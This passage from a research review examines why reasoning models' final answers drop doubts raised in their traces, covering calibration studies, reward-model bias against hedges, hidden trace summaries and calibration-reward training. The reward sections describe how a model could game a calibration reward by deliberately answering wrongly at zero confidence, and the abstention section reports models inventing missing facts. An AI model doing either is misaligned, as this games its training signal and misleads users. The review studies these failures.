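Four instruction-tuned models (Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B and two sizes of Qwen3-VL) answered questions with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The team also tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which was trained to reason. The questions came from OK-VQA (general knowledge about pictures), MathVista, MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level questions) and Oxford-IIIT Pet (cat and dog breeds). Oxford-IIIT Pet served as a control because reasoning should help little with identifying breeds.

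Welch and colleagues measured confidence in several ways, including:

- the probability of the answer's tokens;
- a self-report, in which the model says whether its answer is correct and the score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no";
- agreement among ten sampled answers.

Each measure's score is its prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if the measure ranks every right answer above every wrong one and 0 if the ranking is random. Each cell below gives the scores for Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning, then with prompted reasoning, then for the Thinking version.

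| Questions | Accuracy | Answer probability | Self-report | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 55.9% → 52.1% → 56.0% | 0.525 → 0.241 → 0.110 | 0.465 → 0.441 → 0.190 | 0.436 → 0.478 → 0.502 |
| MathVista | 63.6% → 70.4% → 80.3% | 0.432 → 0.219 → 0.011 | 0.473 → 0.557 → 0.291 | 0.345 → 0.684 → 0.767 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 38.1% → 46.0% → 56.6% | 0.450 → 0.123 → 0.357 | 0.380 → 0.409 → 0.112 | 0.107 → 0.434 → 0.455 |
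| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79.3% → 76.2% → 77.2% | 0.710 → 0.231 → 0.120 | 0.709 → 0.314 → 0.538 | 0.525 → 0.264 → 0.223 |

Reasoning made the answer's probability a worse guide to correctness on all four datasets. On MathVista, the Thinking model was right 80% of the time, but the probability of its answer barely helped identify which answers were right. Agreement usually became a better guide with reasoning. Welch and colleagues call it robust, but that description doesn't fit the pet photographs, where its score fell by half or more.

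To see whether the trace raised confidence more for right answers than for wrong ones, they then sorted questions by whether reasoning had corrected the answer, made it wrong or left it unchanged. The probability of the answer tended to rise in every group, even when reasoning had turned a right answer into a wrong one. They also followed the probability of the final answer through MathVista traces, and the curves for right and wrong answers stayed close together throughout. In one example, the correct length is 2 inches, but a model answers 3 with and without reasoning, and the trace makes it more confident in that answer.

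Confidence rises by different amounts on different questions, for reasons unrelated to correctness, which makes the ranking of answers by confidence less accurate. For example, a right answer might go from 0.70 to 0.97 while a wrong one goes from 0.40 to 0.99. An equal rise for every answer would leave the ranking unchanged. One reason for the uneven rise seems to be how often the answer appears in the trace. Answers that appeared more often had higher probability, even among wrong answers. Trace length doesn't explain the rise, since longer traces went with lower confidence.

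To test the effect of these mentions, Welch and colleagues replaced every occurrence of the predicted answer in the trace with a mask and recalculated the answer's probability. As a control, they masked the same number of random tokens. These are the prediction rejection ratios for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| What precedes the answer | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
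| Trace with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Trace with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

Masking the answer recovered 94% of the loss on OK-VQA but only 21% on MathVista. A mathematical trace can imply its result without stating it, and masking a number can remove a step the reasoning depends on. Explicit mentions of the answer therefore explain most of the effect for short factual answers, but not for mathematics.

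### Does the same thing happen without images?

Welch and colleagues argue that images create a special risk, because a picture can stay ambiguous while the text about it settles on one reading. Text-only models don't have that problem, and the evidence on them is mixed.

*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that certain expressions in the reasoning tend to raise confidence excessively in both instruction-tuned and reasoning models, which fits the conditioning explanation. By contrast, *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that the confidence of models trained by reinforcement learning after a completed trace was a strong enough signal to pick out reliable traces, but that selecting traces by confidence made the results worse for models trained by a form of distillation. The effect of a trace on confidence may therefore depend on the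 training method as much as on the presence of images.

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) similarly propose that a model locks in an early hypothesis and grows more confident as it reasons. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions. The model did keep giving some wrong answers with full confidence when it reasoned for longer. But calibration error fell from 10.4 points to 1.5 as the reasoning budget grew from about 128 tokens to 2,048, although their theory predicted that it would eventually rise. They also report overconfidence of more than 25 points at every budget, which is impossible for the same set of answers because calibration error can't be smaller than the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

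A model may also settle on its answer before the reasoning trace begins. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut traces from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at every tenth of their length. They made the model answer at each cut and measured how often that answer matched its final one. If the match rate didn't rise steadily over the trace, they classed the model as prematurely confident. On commonsense questions, those traces averaged 0.47 logical flaws, against 0.17 for the others. The relative difference was much smaller on graduate-level science, at 2.78 against 2.50.

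The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the trace's reasoning. If the labels are right, some confident answers weren't based on the trace, so the trace can't have produced their confidence. But o3-mini assigned the labels, and the published example is unconvincing. Its question asks which idea James might not like. The trace says he would probably favour option D, and the model picks A, which is consistent with favouring D.

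Even where conditioning clearly occurs, it explains why the answer repeats the conclusion but not why it drops the doubt. Welch and colleagues measured probabilities, not wording, and they required the models to put a bare answer inside tags, usually one or two words, which left no room for a hedge. By the same mechanism, a trace that contains "I'm not sure the ladder is 5 metres long" should also make a caveat about the ladder more likely.

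### The trace and the answer have different styles

*State over Tokens* (2025) points out that training shapes the answer's text to present a solution, while the reasoning only has to help produce one. In DeepSeek-R1's training, for example, the helpfulness score covered only the final summary. If such training favours assured prose, the answer will sound more certain than the reasoning trace even when the model's internal confidence is the same for both. The effect would be larger if the trace's hesitation is partly a learned style, as the evidence on fine-tuning suggests.

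Helpfulness scores usually come from a reward model, which developers train on preferences between responses and then use to score new ones. Reward models seem to give hedged statements lower scores. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), one gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with words of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. The human preferences in the underlying data were also biased against hedges but did not favour words of certainty. Training on such preferences should produce "It is 19" more often than "It is definitely 19", which matches the plain tone of many final answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested gave higher scores to responses with high stated confidence.

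The bias persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader of a major reward-model benchmark, on the same answers with and without the opening words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five preferred a plain wrong answer to the same wrong answer with a hedge, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the hedged one higher. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

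None of these experiments involved a reasoning trace. No study seems to have measured directly whether the difference in tone comes from training the answer, but not the trace, for helpfulness. DeepSeek's paper describes how the team built the helpfulness score but reports no test of its effect on hedging.

Tülu 3 fits this explanation least well. Preference training raised its abstention recall by 10 points at both model sizes, whereas a general bias against doubt should have lowered it. A model could learn to decline more questions while hedging fewer of its answers, but the result still shows that preference training doesn't always suppress doubt.

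### How the explanations fit together

Several of these explanations can apply to one answer. In the ladder problem, rewards for correct answers favour giving a speed over asking for the length. Once the trace includes an assumed length, the speed follows almost automatically, and a preference for clean prose keeps the assumption out of the final answer. Resolution can't combine with the other explanations for the same doubt, but it can explain some answers while they explain the rest.

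When asked for a number, reasoning models usually state their confidence more accurately than comparable models, and removing the trace made the distilled R1 model's stated confidence less informative. This counts against a strong version of the conditioning explanation, in which the trace's conclusion wipes out the doubt, because a confidence score given after the trace would then be nearly useless. Enough information about the doubt therefore remains after the trace for the model to express it as a number. This fits the scoring and style explanations, in which the model can express doubt but has little reason to in an ordinary answer.

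The self-reports in the vision-language study showed no systematic inflation, but they can't settle the point. By the paper's definition, the model saw the question, the image and its answer when it rated itself, but not its original trace. Asking a model for a number doesn't always give a useful measure of its confidence. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) inserted a request for confidence into unfinished traces, and the model mostly chose one of the two highest categories or, on a scale from 0 to 99, either 98 or 99. The request told the model not to reason about its confidence, which may have made the numbers less useful.

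### An experiment to separate them

A good test would start with traces in which people have marked the doubts still unresolved at the end. It would keep each trace fixed and change only what comes after it. *TrAC* (2026) does a simple version of this by adding "The final answer is" to a finished trace and having the model answer again. In its example algebra problem, the trace ends at x − 2 = 8 and the model first answers 8. The second time, it answers 10, which the reasoning supports. This method can catch an answer that doesn't follow from its trace, but a test of doubt would also need full replies, with room for a caveat.

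For each trace, the model would write an ordinary answer and separately state its confidence. If the confidence is low and the answer has no caveat, the doubt remained after the reasoning but was left out of the answer. If the confidence is high despite an unresolved doubt in the trace, conditioning becomes a more likely explanation. Distinguishing scoring from style would require retraining copies of the same model with different rewards. Fein and colleagues have already built one tool for this, a correction that reduces a reward model's penalty for hedging.

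| Explanation | Change | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| The doubt was resolved | Use only traces with an unresolved doubt | Most answers already mention it |
| Guessing scores better | Retrain with a penalty for wrong answers | More abstentions, few new caveats |
| The trace settled on a conclusion | Mask the conclusion in the same trace | More caveats without retraining |
| The answer has its own style | Retrain with a reward that doesn't penalise hedges | More caveats, with mostly the same answers |

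The masking test would need the random-token control from the vision-language study, because gaps in a trace could prompt caveats by themselves. The retrained models would also have to continue from the same fixed traces. Otherwise a new reward could change the reasoning as well as the answer, and a new caveat might reflect a new doubt in the reasoning.

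## What do readers see of the reasoning, and how does its doubt affect them?

The reasoning trace may contain a doubt that the final answer omits, but users of the main commercial assistants usually can't read the trace. They see either a model-written summary or nothing.

### From raw traces to summaries

OpenAI has withheld its raw reasoning traces from the start. When it released o1 in September 2024, ChatGPT showed some details of the reasoning but not the tokens themselves. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason, which the software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took to mean that it didn't want other companies to train their models on its reasoning. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025), OpenAI later made its summaries of the reasoning more detailed and added a step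 in which the model reviews its raw reasoning, removes unsafe content and simplifies complex ideas.

In 2025, Anthropic made the opposite choice and showed Claude's reasoning "in raw form", partly because this would make answers easier to understand and check. It has since changed course, and *Thinking*, its guide for developers from late 2026, states that no setting returns the raw reasoning. Developers who use Claude in their own software can request a summary written by a different model. On the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, they get no reasoning text unless they ask for it. The response still contains the full reasoning, but it is encrypted so that developers can't read it. Several recent models may also refuse to reproduce their reasoning in the answer.

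Claude app users can open a "Thinking" section above the answer to read a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic warns that this text sometimes stops early, when its safety systems flag potentially harmful information in the reasoning.

OpenAI had a similar policy for developers in mid-2026. According to its *Reasoning models*, a guide to models such as GPT-5.5, developers can't get the raw reasoning and receive a summary only if they request one. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which covers the older o3 and o4-mini, gives safety as the reason for withholding the raw reasoning.

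According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all show what appear to be summaries of their models' reasoning. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Improving Clarity with 'Quote Important Thought'*, a Gemini user complained that the words change in the summary and that nobody can tell whether it is accurate.

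Full traces are still available from open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that host the model can pass on its raw reasoning, and adds that OpenAI's hosted models won't offer this for now. Most evidence on doubt in traces therefore concerns a kind of text that users of the largest assistants never see.

### What a summary can do to doubt

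A good summary could serve a reader better than the full trace by leaving out the doubts that the model settled and keeping those it didn't. In the leap-year example, a good summary of the run that did the division would be "Confirmed that 2028 is a leap year and counted 19 days". For the other run, it would be "Counted 19 days, assuming without checking that 2028 is a leap year". But a model told to be brief could easily write "Counted the days and got 19", which is true of both runs, and the reader would lose the only sign that they differed.

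Palod and colleagues published a trace of DeepSeek-R1 evaluating an integral, together with a summary by GPT-4o-mini, which they had told to highlight "key events and outcomes" in under 250 words. In the trace, the model states a rule for integrals of this type, writes "But wait: Is that property always valid?", and derives the rule to check it. The summary states and applies the rule but leaves out the question and the derivation.

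This summary doesn't mislead the reader about the answer, which was correct, and the model had resolved its doubt. But the reader can no longer tell whether the model derived the rule or merely remembered it, because the summary might have read exactly the same if the model had skipped the derivation.

The SELFDOUBT study, which had only summaries for three of its models, gives some indirect evidence of how often summaries drop doubt. Summaries without hedges were common for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rare for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so how much hedging readers see varies widely between products. Counting hedges and checks in the summaries still helped predict errors, which suggests some useful doubt survives. But the raw traces of these models are secret, so outsiders can't calculate how much was lost. They could measure this with an open-weight model by marking the unresolved doubts in its traces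 and counting how many appear in the summaries.

### Trusting less and judging better

Even when readers see a doubt, it helps them only if it makes them reject wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose a reader sees 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones and has to decide which to accept:

| Where the hedges are | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
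| Nowhere | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| On every answer | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Mostly on wrong answers | 38 | 15 | 73 |

Hedging every answer lowers the reader's trust. In this example, it prevents 15 mistakes but also makes the reader reject 15 more right answers, so the number of correct decisions stays at 50. Hedging mostly the wrong answers raises discrimination (the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones) from 0 to 46 points. If an experiment reports only a fall in trust, we can't tell whether discrimination improved.

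### Traces, summaries and explanations compared

Palod and colleagues tested how different kinds of reasoning affect people who can't easily check the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates and gave them problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each participant judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems, four of them right and four wrong, and earned an extra 25 cents for each correct judgment.

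The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone;
- the answer with DeepSeek-R1's full trace;
- the answer with GPT-4o-mini's summary of the trace;
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model, DeepSeek-V3, argued that the answer was correct;
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek-V3 gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

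The last column of the table is the difference between the other two.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

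Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the trace accepted more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and no more wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw the two-sided explanation did. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which is the paper's measure of false trust, was 47.3% with the answer alone, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with the two-sided explanation.

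These differences may not be reliable. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so two groups could differ by up to 14 points by chance. The main results are also reported without significance tests. The drop in accepted wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9% is well within that range. The trace's effect on right answers, a rise of 14.6 points, is at the edge of what chance could produce.

The two-sided explanation is the condition closest to showing readers a doubt, but the doubt didn't come from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For the integral, DeepSeek-V3 argued against the correct answer by listing mistakes someone could have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A model can write such a list for any answer, whether or not the original reasoning contained a doubt.

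Visible confusion in some traces may have led readers to reject wrong answers. Participants said that 43.5% of the traces did not help them understand how the model had reached its answer. They accepted 35.6% of the answers that came with those traces, compared with 86.7% of the answers whose traces they found helpful. Their judgments were also correct more often when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7% against 55.8%). But participants rated each trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer. Palod and colleagues didn't measure how much doubt each trace contained.

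### Reasoning rewritten as an argument

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, ran a larger, preregistered experiment with 752 people. Participants played hiring managers and decided whether to hire each of 40 candidates, first alone and then after seeing a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the model had only scores for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit and knew that the model lacked it. The formula that determined which candidates were good hires gave personality fit the most weight, so the model was more accurate than people without that score but less accurate than people with it.

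One group saw only the recommendation, after a message that the AI was thinking. A second group also saw brief reasoning with one line of argument, and a third also saw extensive reasoning with three.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, extra information | Gain in accuracy from the extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
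| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Extensive reasoning raised participants' agreement with the model by 2.0 points when they had the same information as the model and by 4.4 points when they knew more. Brief reasoning had about the same effect. The extra trust was useful for the first 20 candidates, where the model was the better judge, and harmful for the rest.

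Chen and colleagues infer from the last column that reasoning made people neglect information that only they had. The higher agreement with a less informed model supports this, but the column probably exaggerates the harm. Each gain is the accuracy on the second 20 candidates minus the accuracy on the first 20, and the reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate on the first 20. If it raised accuracy on the first 20 by one point and didn't change accuracy on the second 20, the gain would shrink by one point.

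The more serious limitation for our question is that participants never saw hesitant reasoning. Gemini's original text was too long to show, so the researchers had a model rewrite it. For the extensive version, they asked for three reasons "that support the final decision". For the brief version, they required a clear decision and ruled out phrases like "difficult to decide". The rewritten reasoning resembles the one-sided explanation in the exam study, the only condition there in which people accepted more wrong answers than when they saw the answer alone. The finding may apply to product summaries that read like arguments for the answer, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a raw trace full of second thoughts.

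### Hedges in the right and wrong places

Neither experiment changed the amount of doubt in a trace while keeping the answer fixed. The closest evidence concerns hedges in messages addressed to the reader. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites a study of hedged answers, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), in which hedges lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers. The 2026 paper's own experiment tested whether it matters which messages contain the hedge.

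The experiment used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 picks it out from 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the model chose, only its message. The 210 participants read the recorded conversations and said how they would respond to each of the model's moves, for example by accepting it or asking for an explanation. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

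Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves. In the original, the model often just repeated the person's vague description. The second version added a precise description of the piece the model had placed. The third and fourth included this description and also hedged some moves. In the third, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the fourth, a program added a hedge whenever the model's estimates were spread over many pieces. The fifth kept the original messages but showed the board.

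| What participants saw | Apparent confidence (0–100) | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| With precise description | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| With hedges on wrong moves only | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| With hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
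| Original message and the board | 83.3 | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

The model sounded about equally unsure in the two hedged versions, but they affected people's decisions very differently. When the hedges appeared only on wrong moves, people discriminated between right and wrong moves about as well as those who could see the board. Discrimination was 27.3 points lower when the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty.

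The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its mistakes. Of the moves that the program hedged, 69% were wrong, but so were about 64% of all moves, so placing the hedges at random would have worked almost as well. Participants accepted 49% of the right moves that the program hedged, compared with 87% of the same moves when they saw only a description. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. However, the overall difference in discrimination between the version with hedges and the one with descriptions alone (10.0 against 21.5 points) could be due to chance, so the experiment shows more clearly that these hedges failed to help than that they did harm.

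The precise description improved people's decisions without making the model sound less confident. People could compare it with their own instruction and spot a wrong piece. A caveat such as "assuming 2028 is a leap year" might help similarly, because it gives the reader a fact to check, while "I'm not sure" only lowers the reader's trust.

People in this study judged recordings, so their choices had no consequences. Only someone who already knew the right answers could have placed the most useful hedges, but hedges in reasoning traces may still be better placed than the ones the program added. In the SELFDOUBT study, the balance of hedges and checks in a trace predicted errors fairly well, while GPT-4.1's uncertainty predicted them no better than chance on the moves in this experiment (AUROC 0.5). But a program counted those hedges and checks. A person who skims several pages of "wait" and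 "let me check" may not get the same information from them, particularly when most of the doubts concern steps that the model later confirmed.

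## What makes a model report its remaining doubt?

A caveat helps readers most when it appears on wrong answers and names the fact in doubt. Asking the model for caveats only partly works. The system prompt in *AbstentionBench* made models abstain more often, but when Gani and colleagues prompted models for faithful wording, the models' words did not move closer to their internal confidence. Other remedies act while the model is reasoning, change what training rewards, or use the finished reasoning trace. Most produce a number or a signal for another program, and few change the text the user reads.

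### Interrupting the reasoning

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, argue that models often recognise that a question has no answer but fail to act on it. They tested five open-weight reasoning models, three distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and two from the Qwen3 family, on competition problems altered to be unanswerable, for example by deleting a key number. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" and give a reason if information was missing.

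The models failed in two ways. Sometimes they invented the missing detail, such as a $9.99 handling charge, and answered. More often they repeated the same reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit without answering. On easier word problems, they more often invented a detail.

To find out whether these models had noticed the gap, Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed traces at many points and made the models answer immediately. In more than half of the circular traces, the model replied "I don't know" at least once. When asked why the question was unanswerable, the models usually gave the right reason. However, asking this reveals that something is missing, and a model interrupted many times during a long trace has many chances to say "I don't know".

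The hidden states give better evidence. The team trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these states, on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. By the end of the trace, it sorted new problems with over 80% accuracy for most of the models. It also worked on a different collection of word problems (AUROC 0.87 to 0.97), so it had learned more than the quirks of one dataset. Still, a probe can find information that the model does not use.

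The researchers also measured the model's confidence in the reply "I don't know" at the stopping points. They took the probability of the most likely token at each of the n positions in the reply and calculated the geometric mean:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, C is about 0.76. C was lower in failed traces than in traces ending in a correct abstention, and the failed traces also produced "I don't know" at fewer stopping points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models detect the gap but lack the confidence to abstain. But the two groups of traces answered different questions, and the gaps may have been harder to detect in the questions where the models failed.

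### Reinforcing the recognition

Their intervention is a stronger test because it compares the same trace before and after a change. As the model writes the trace, the probe estimates the probability that the question is unanswerable. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the software inserts a warning into the reasoning that information may be missing, with instructions not to make unstated assumptions and to stop and reply "I don't know" if the reasoning depends on missing values. The software also lets the model finish early.

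At the point where the probe triggered the intervention, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B replied "I don't know" to 24.5% of the questions before the insertion and 80.6% after it. Its average confidence in that reply rose from 77.1% to 86.8%. The table shows the final results on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable competition problems, with and without the intervention.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems | Invented an answer to them | Solved answerable problems |
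|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 27.8% → 15.7% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 25.0% → 14.8% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 25.0% → 15.9% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 16.6% → 12.4% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 17.9% → 9.5% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

The largest loss on answerable problems was 2.5 points, or seven problems. Most of the extra abstentions replaced circular traces, so invented answers fell by less than abstentions rose, by 4 to 12 points.

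Most of the new abstentions seem to come from recognizing the actual gap in the question, not just from obeying the instruction to say "I don't know". The share of problems for which the models gave the correct reason also rose, by about 80% to 90% as much as the abstentions did.

Letting the models finish early without the instruction made them invent answers more often, with Qwen3-8B's rate rising from 16.6% to 30.3%. This adds to the suspicion that the forced endings in *AbstentionBench* produced some of its definite answers.

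Liu and colleagues also tried intervening as soon as the model answered "I don't know" at a stopping point, without using the probe. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, this lowered accuracy on answerable problems from 70.4% to 64.4%. Many doubts partway through a trace are temporary, so a system that acts on every one will stop some reasoning that would have succeeded.

This remedy changes what the user reads, but it replaces the whole answer, so it can't produce a qualified one such as "19, assuming 2028 is a leap year". It also requires access to the hidden states, and the team tested it only on mathematics, with 2025 models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

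### Rewarding honest confidence

An ordinary accuracy reward gives the same score to every wrong answer, however confident it sounds. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence q, between 0 and 1, and subtract the squared error in that number:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right:

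| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

If p is the chance that the model's answer is right and q is the confidence it reports, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, so the model gains most by reporting its actual chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

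Without the correctness term, a model could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. It would get a perfect score of 0, while the honest 60% answer would average −0.24. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration can be exploited in this way.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to doubt. They then tested it on standard HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets. After answering, the model wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer and then stated its confidence.

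| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error (points) | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |
| The same, tested without the analysis | 61.7% | 9 | 56.5% | 26 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA and not at all elsewhere. It mattered more for calibration than the written analysis did. The researchers also had a model write the same kind of analysis after training it only for correctness, and its calibration errors were still 34 and 39 points.

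The two trained models in this experiment started from the same base, and the one rewarded only for correctness became less calibrated on unfamiliar questions. This supports the scoring explanation for why models sound overconfident more directly than the small changes in Tülu 3 did, although the experiment measured stated confidence rather than caveats.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic reward of log(q) for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of −0.67 and stating 90% gives −0.98, so the honest report again scores higher. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as q approaches 1, so the researchers cap it.

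Adding this reward to a correctness reward could encourage deliberately wrong answers. With natural logarithms and 1 point for a right answer, a model that has a 10% chance of being right and reports 10% confidence would average −0.23 points. It would get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid this problem by having the model write its answer first and training only the confidence it reports afterward.

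On TriviaQA, the calibration error of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 34.6 points to 2.3 while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. On medical exam questions, the error fell from 44.8 to 11.5. On a set of commonsense questions, the error did not improve (28.2 before, 29.3 after), though the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better.

Neither method changes the answer's wording, so a user sees the doubt only if the product displays the number or, in Damani's version, the analysis.

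### A marker during the reasoning

A confidence score at the end can't show which step was doubtful. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a final score with a special "uncertain" marker that the model writes during its reasoning. The reward used for the final score is algebraically identical to Damani's. In the paper's comparison with other methods, the share of wrong answers given more than 50% confidence fell from 88.5% to 3.2%.

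For the marker, the reward depends on the outcome:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0.0 |

If the chance of being right is p, an answer without the marker scores 7p − 2 on average and an answer with it scores 3.5p. The marker therefore raises the average score when p is below about 57%, assuming that writing it doesn't change the answer.

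After training, 58.7% of wrong answers came with a marker, up from 38.0%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of that gain may be due to formatting, because the share of responses with a proper answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%.

Guo, Gu and colleagues mainly use the doubt to decide when the system should search for evidence, and they combine the marker with a probe to do this. In a test of such triggers, the combination flagged 88% of wrong answers, and 80% of the answers it flagged were wrong. Since 53% of all answers were wrong, it must also have flagged about a quarter of the right ones.

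A needless search wastes some time but doesn't mislead the reader, and a search that settles the doubt removes the need for a caveat. The system answered 40.9% of questions correctly when the marker triggered the search and 41.6% when low stated confidence did. A system that searched every time answered 28.4% correctly, though the calibration training may account for some of that difference. With either trigger, if the search doesn't settle the doubt, the training doesn't teach the model to mention it in the final answer.

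### What trained confidence measures

Calibration rewards work best on questions like those used in training. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, offer an explanation. They trained ten small open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-9B, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They then compared the predictions with the probability each model gave to the right option (its accuracy) and with how concentrated its probabilities were:

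consistency = 1 − entropy / log(number of options)

Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. If a model gives 94% to a wrong option and 2% to each of the other three, including the right one, its accuracy is 0.02 but its consistency is 0.79.

On arithmetic questions close to the training data, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence after training had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. On medical topics left out of training, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The same happened when models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine. A trained model can therefore remain confident about an error it would make every time, especially on unfamiliar subjects.

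Yax and colleagues had the models answer without reasoning, and they read the trained confidence with a probe, not from what the models wrote. Reasoning might bring up an alternative that weakens a consistent error, but they did not test this.

Research on reasoning models shows a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar questions. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a supervised warm-up reduced calibration error from 17.6 points to 9.7 on familiar kinds of questions and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. These figures use the average stated confidence across several samples that agree on an answer.

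A model's numerical confidence may also fail to reflect its trace. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that two vision-language models lowered their stated confidence only modestly as researchers masked more of the trace, and raised it when they masked all of it. The distilled R1 model that Yoon and colleagues tested was more sensitive to its trace, so this weakness may not apply to text-only reasoning models.

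### Using the finished trace

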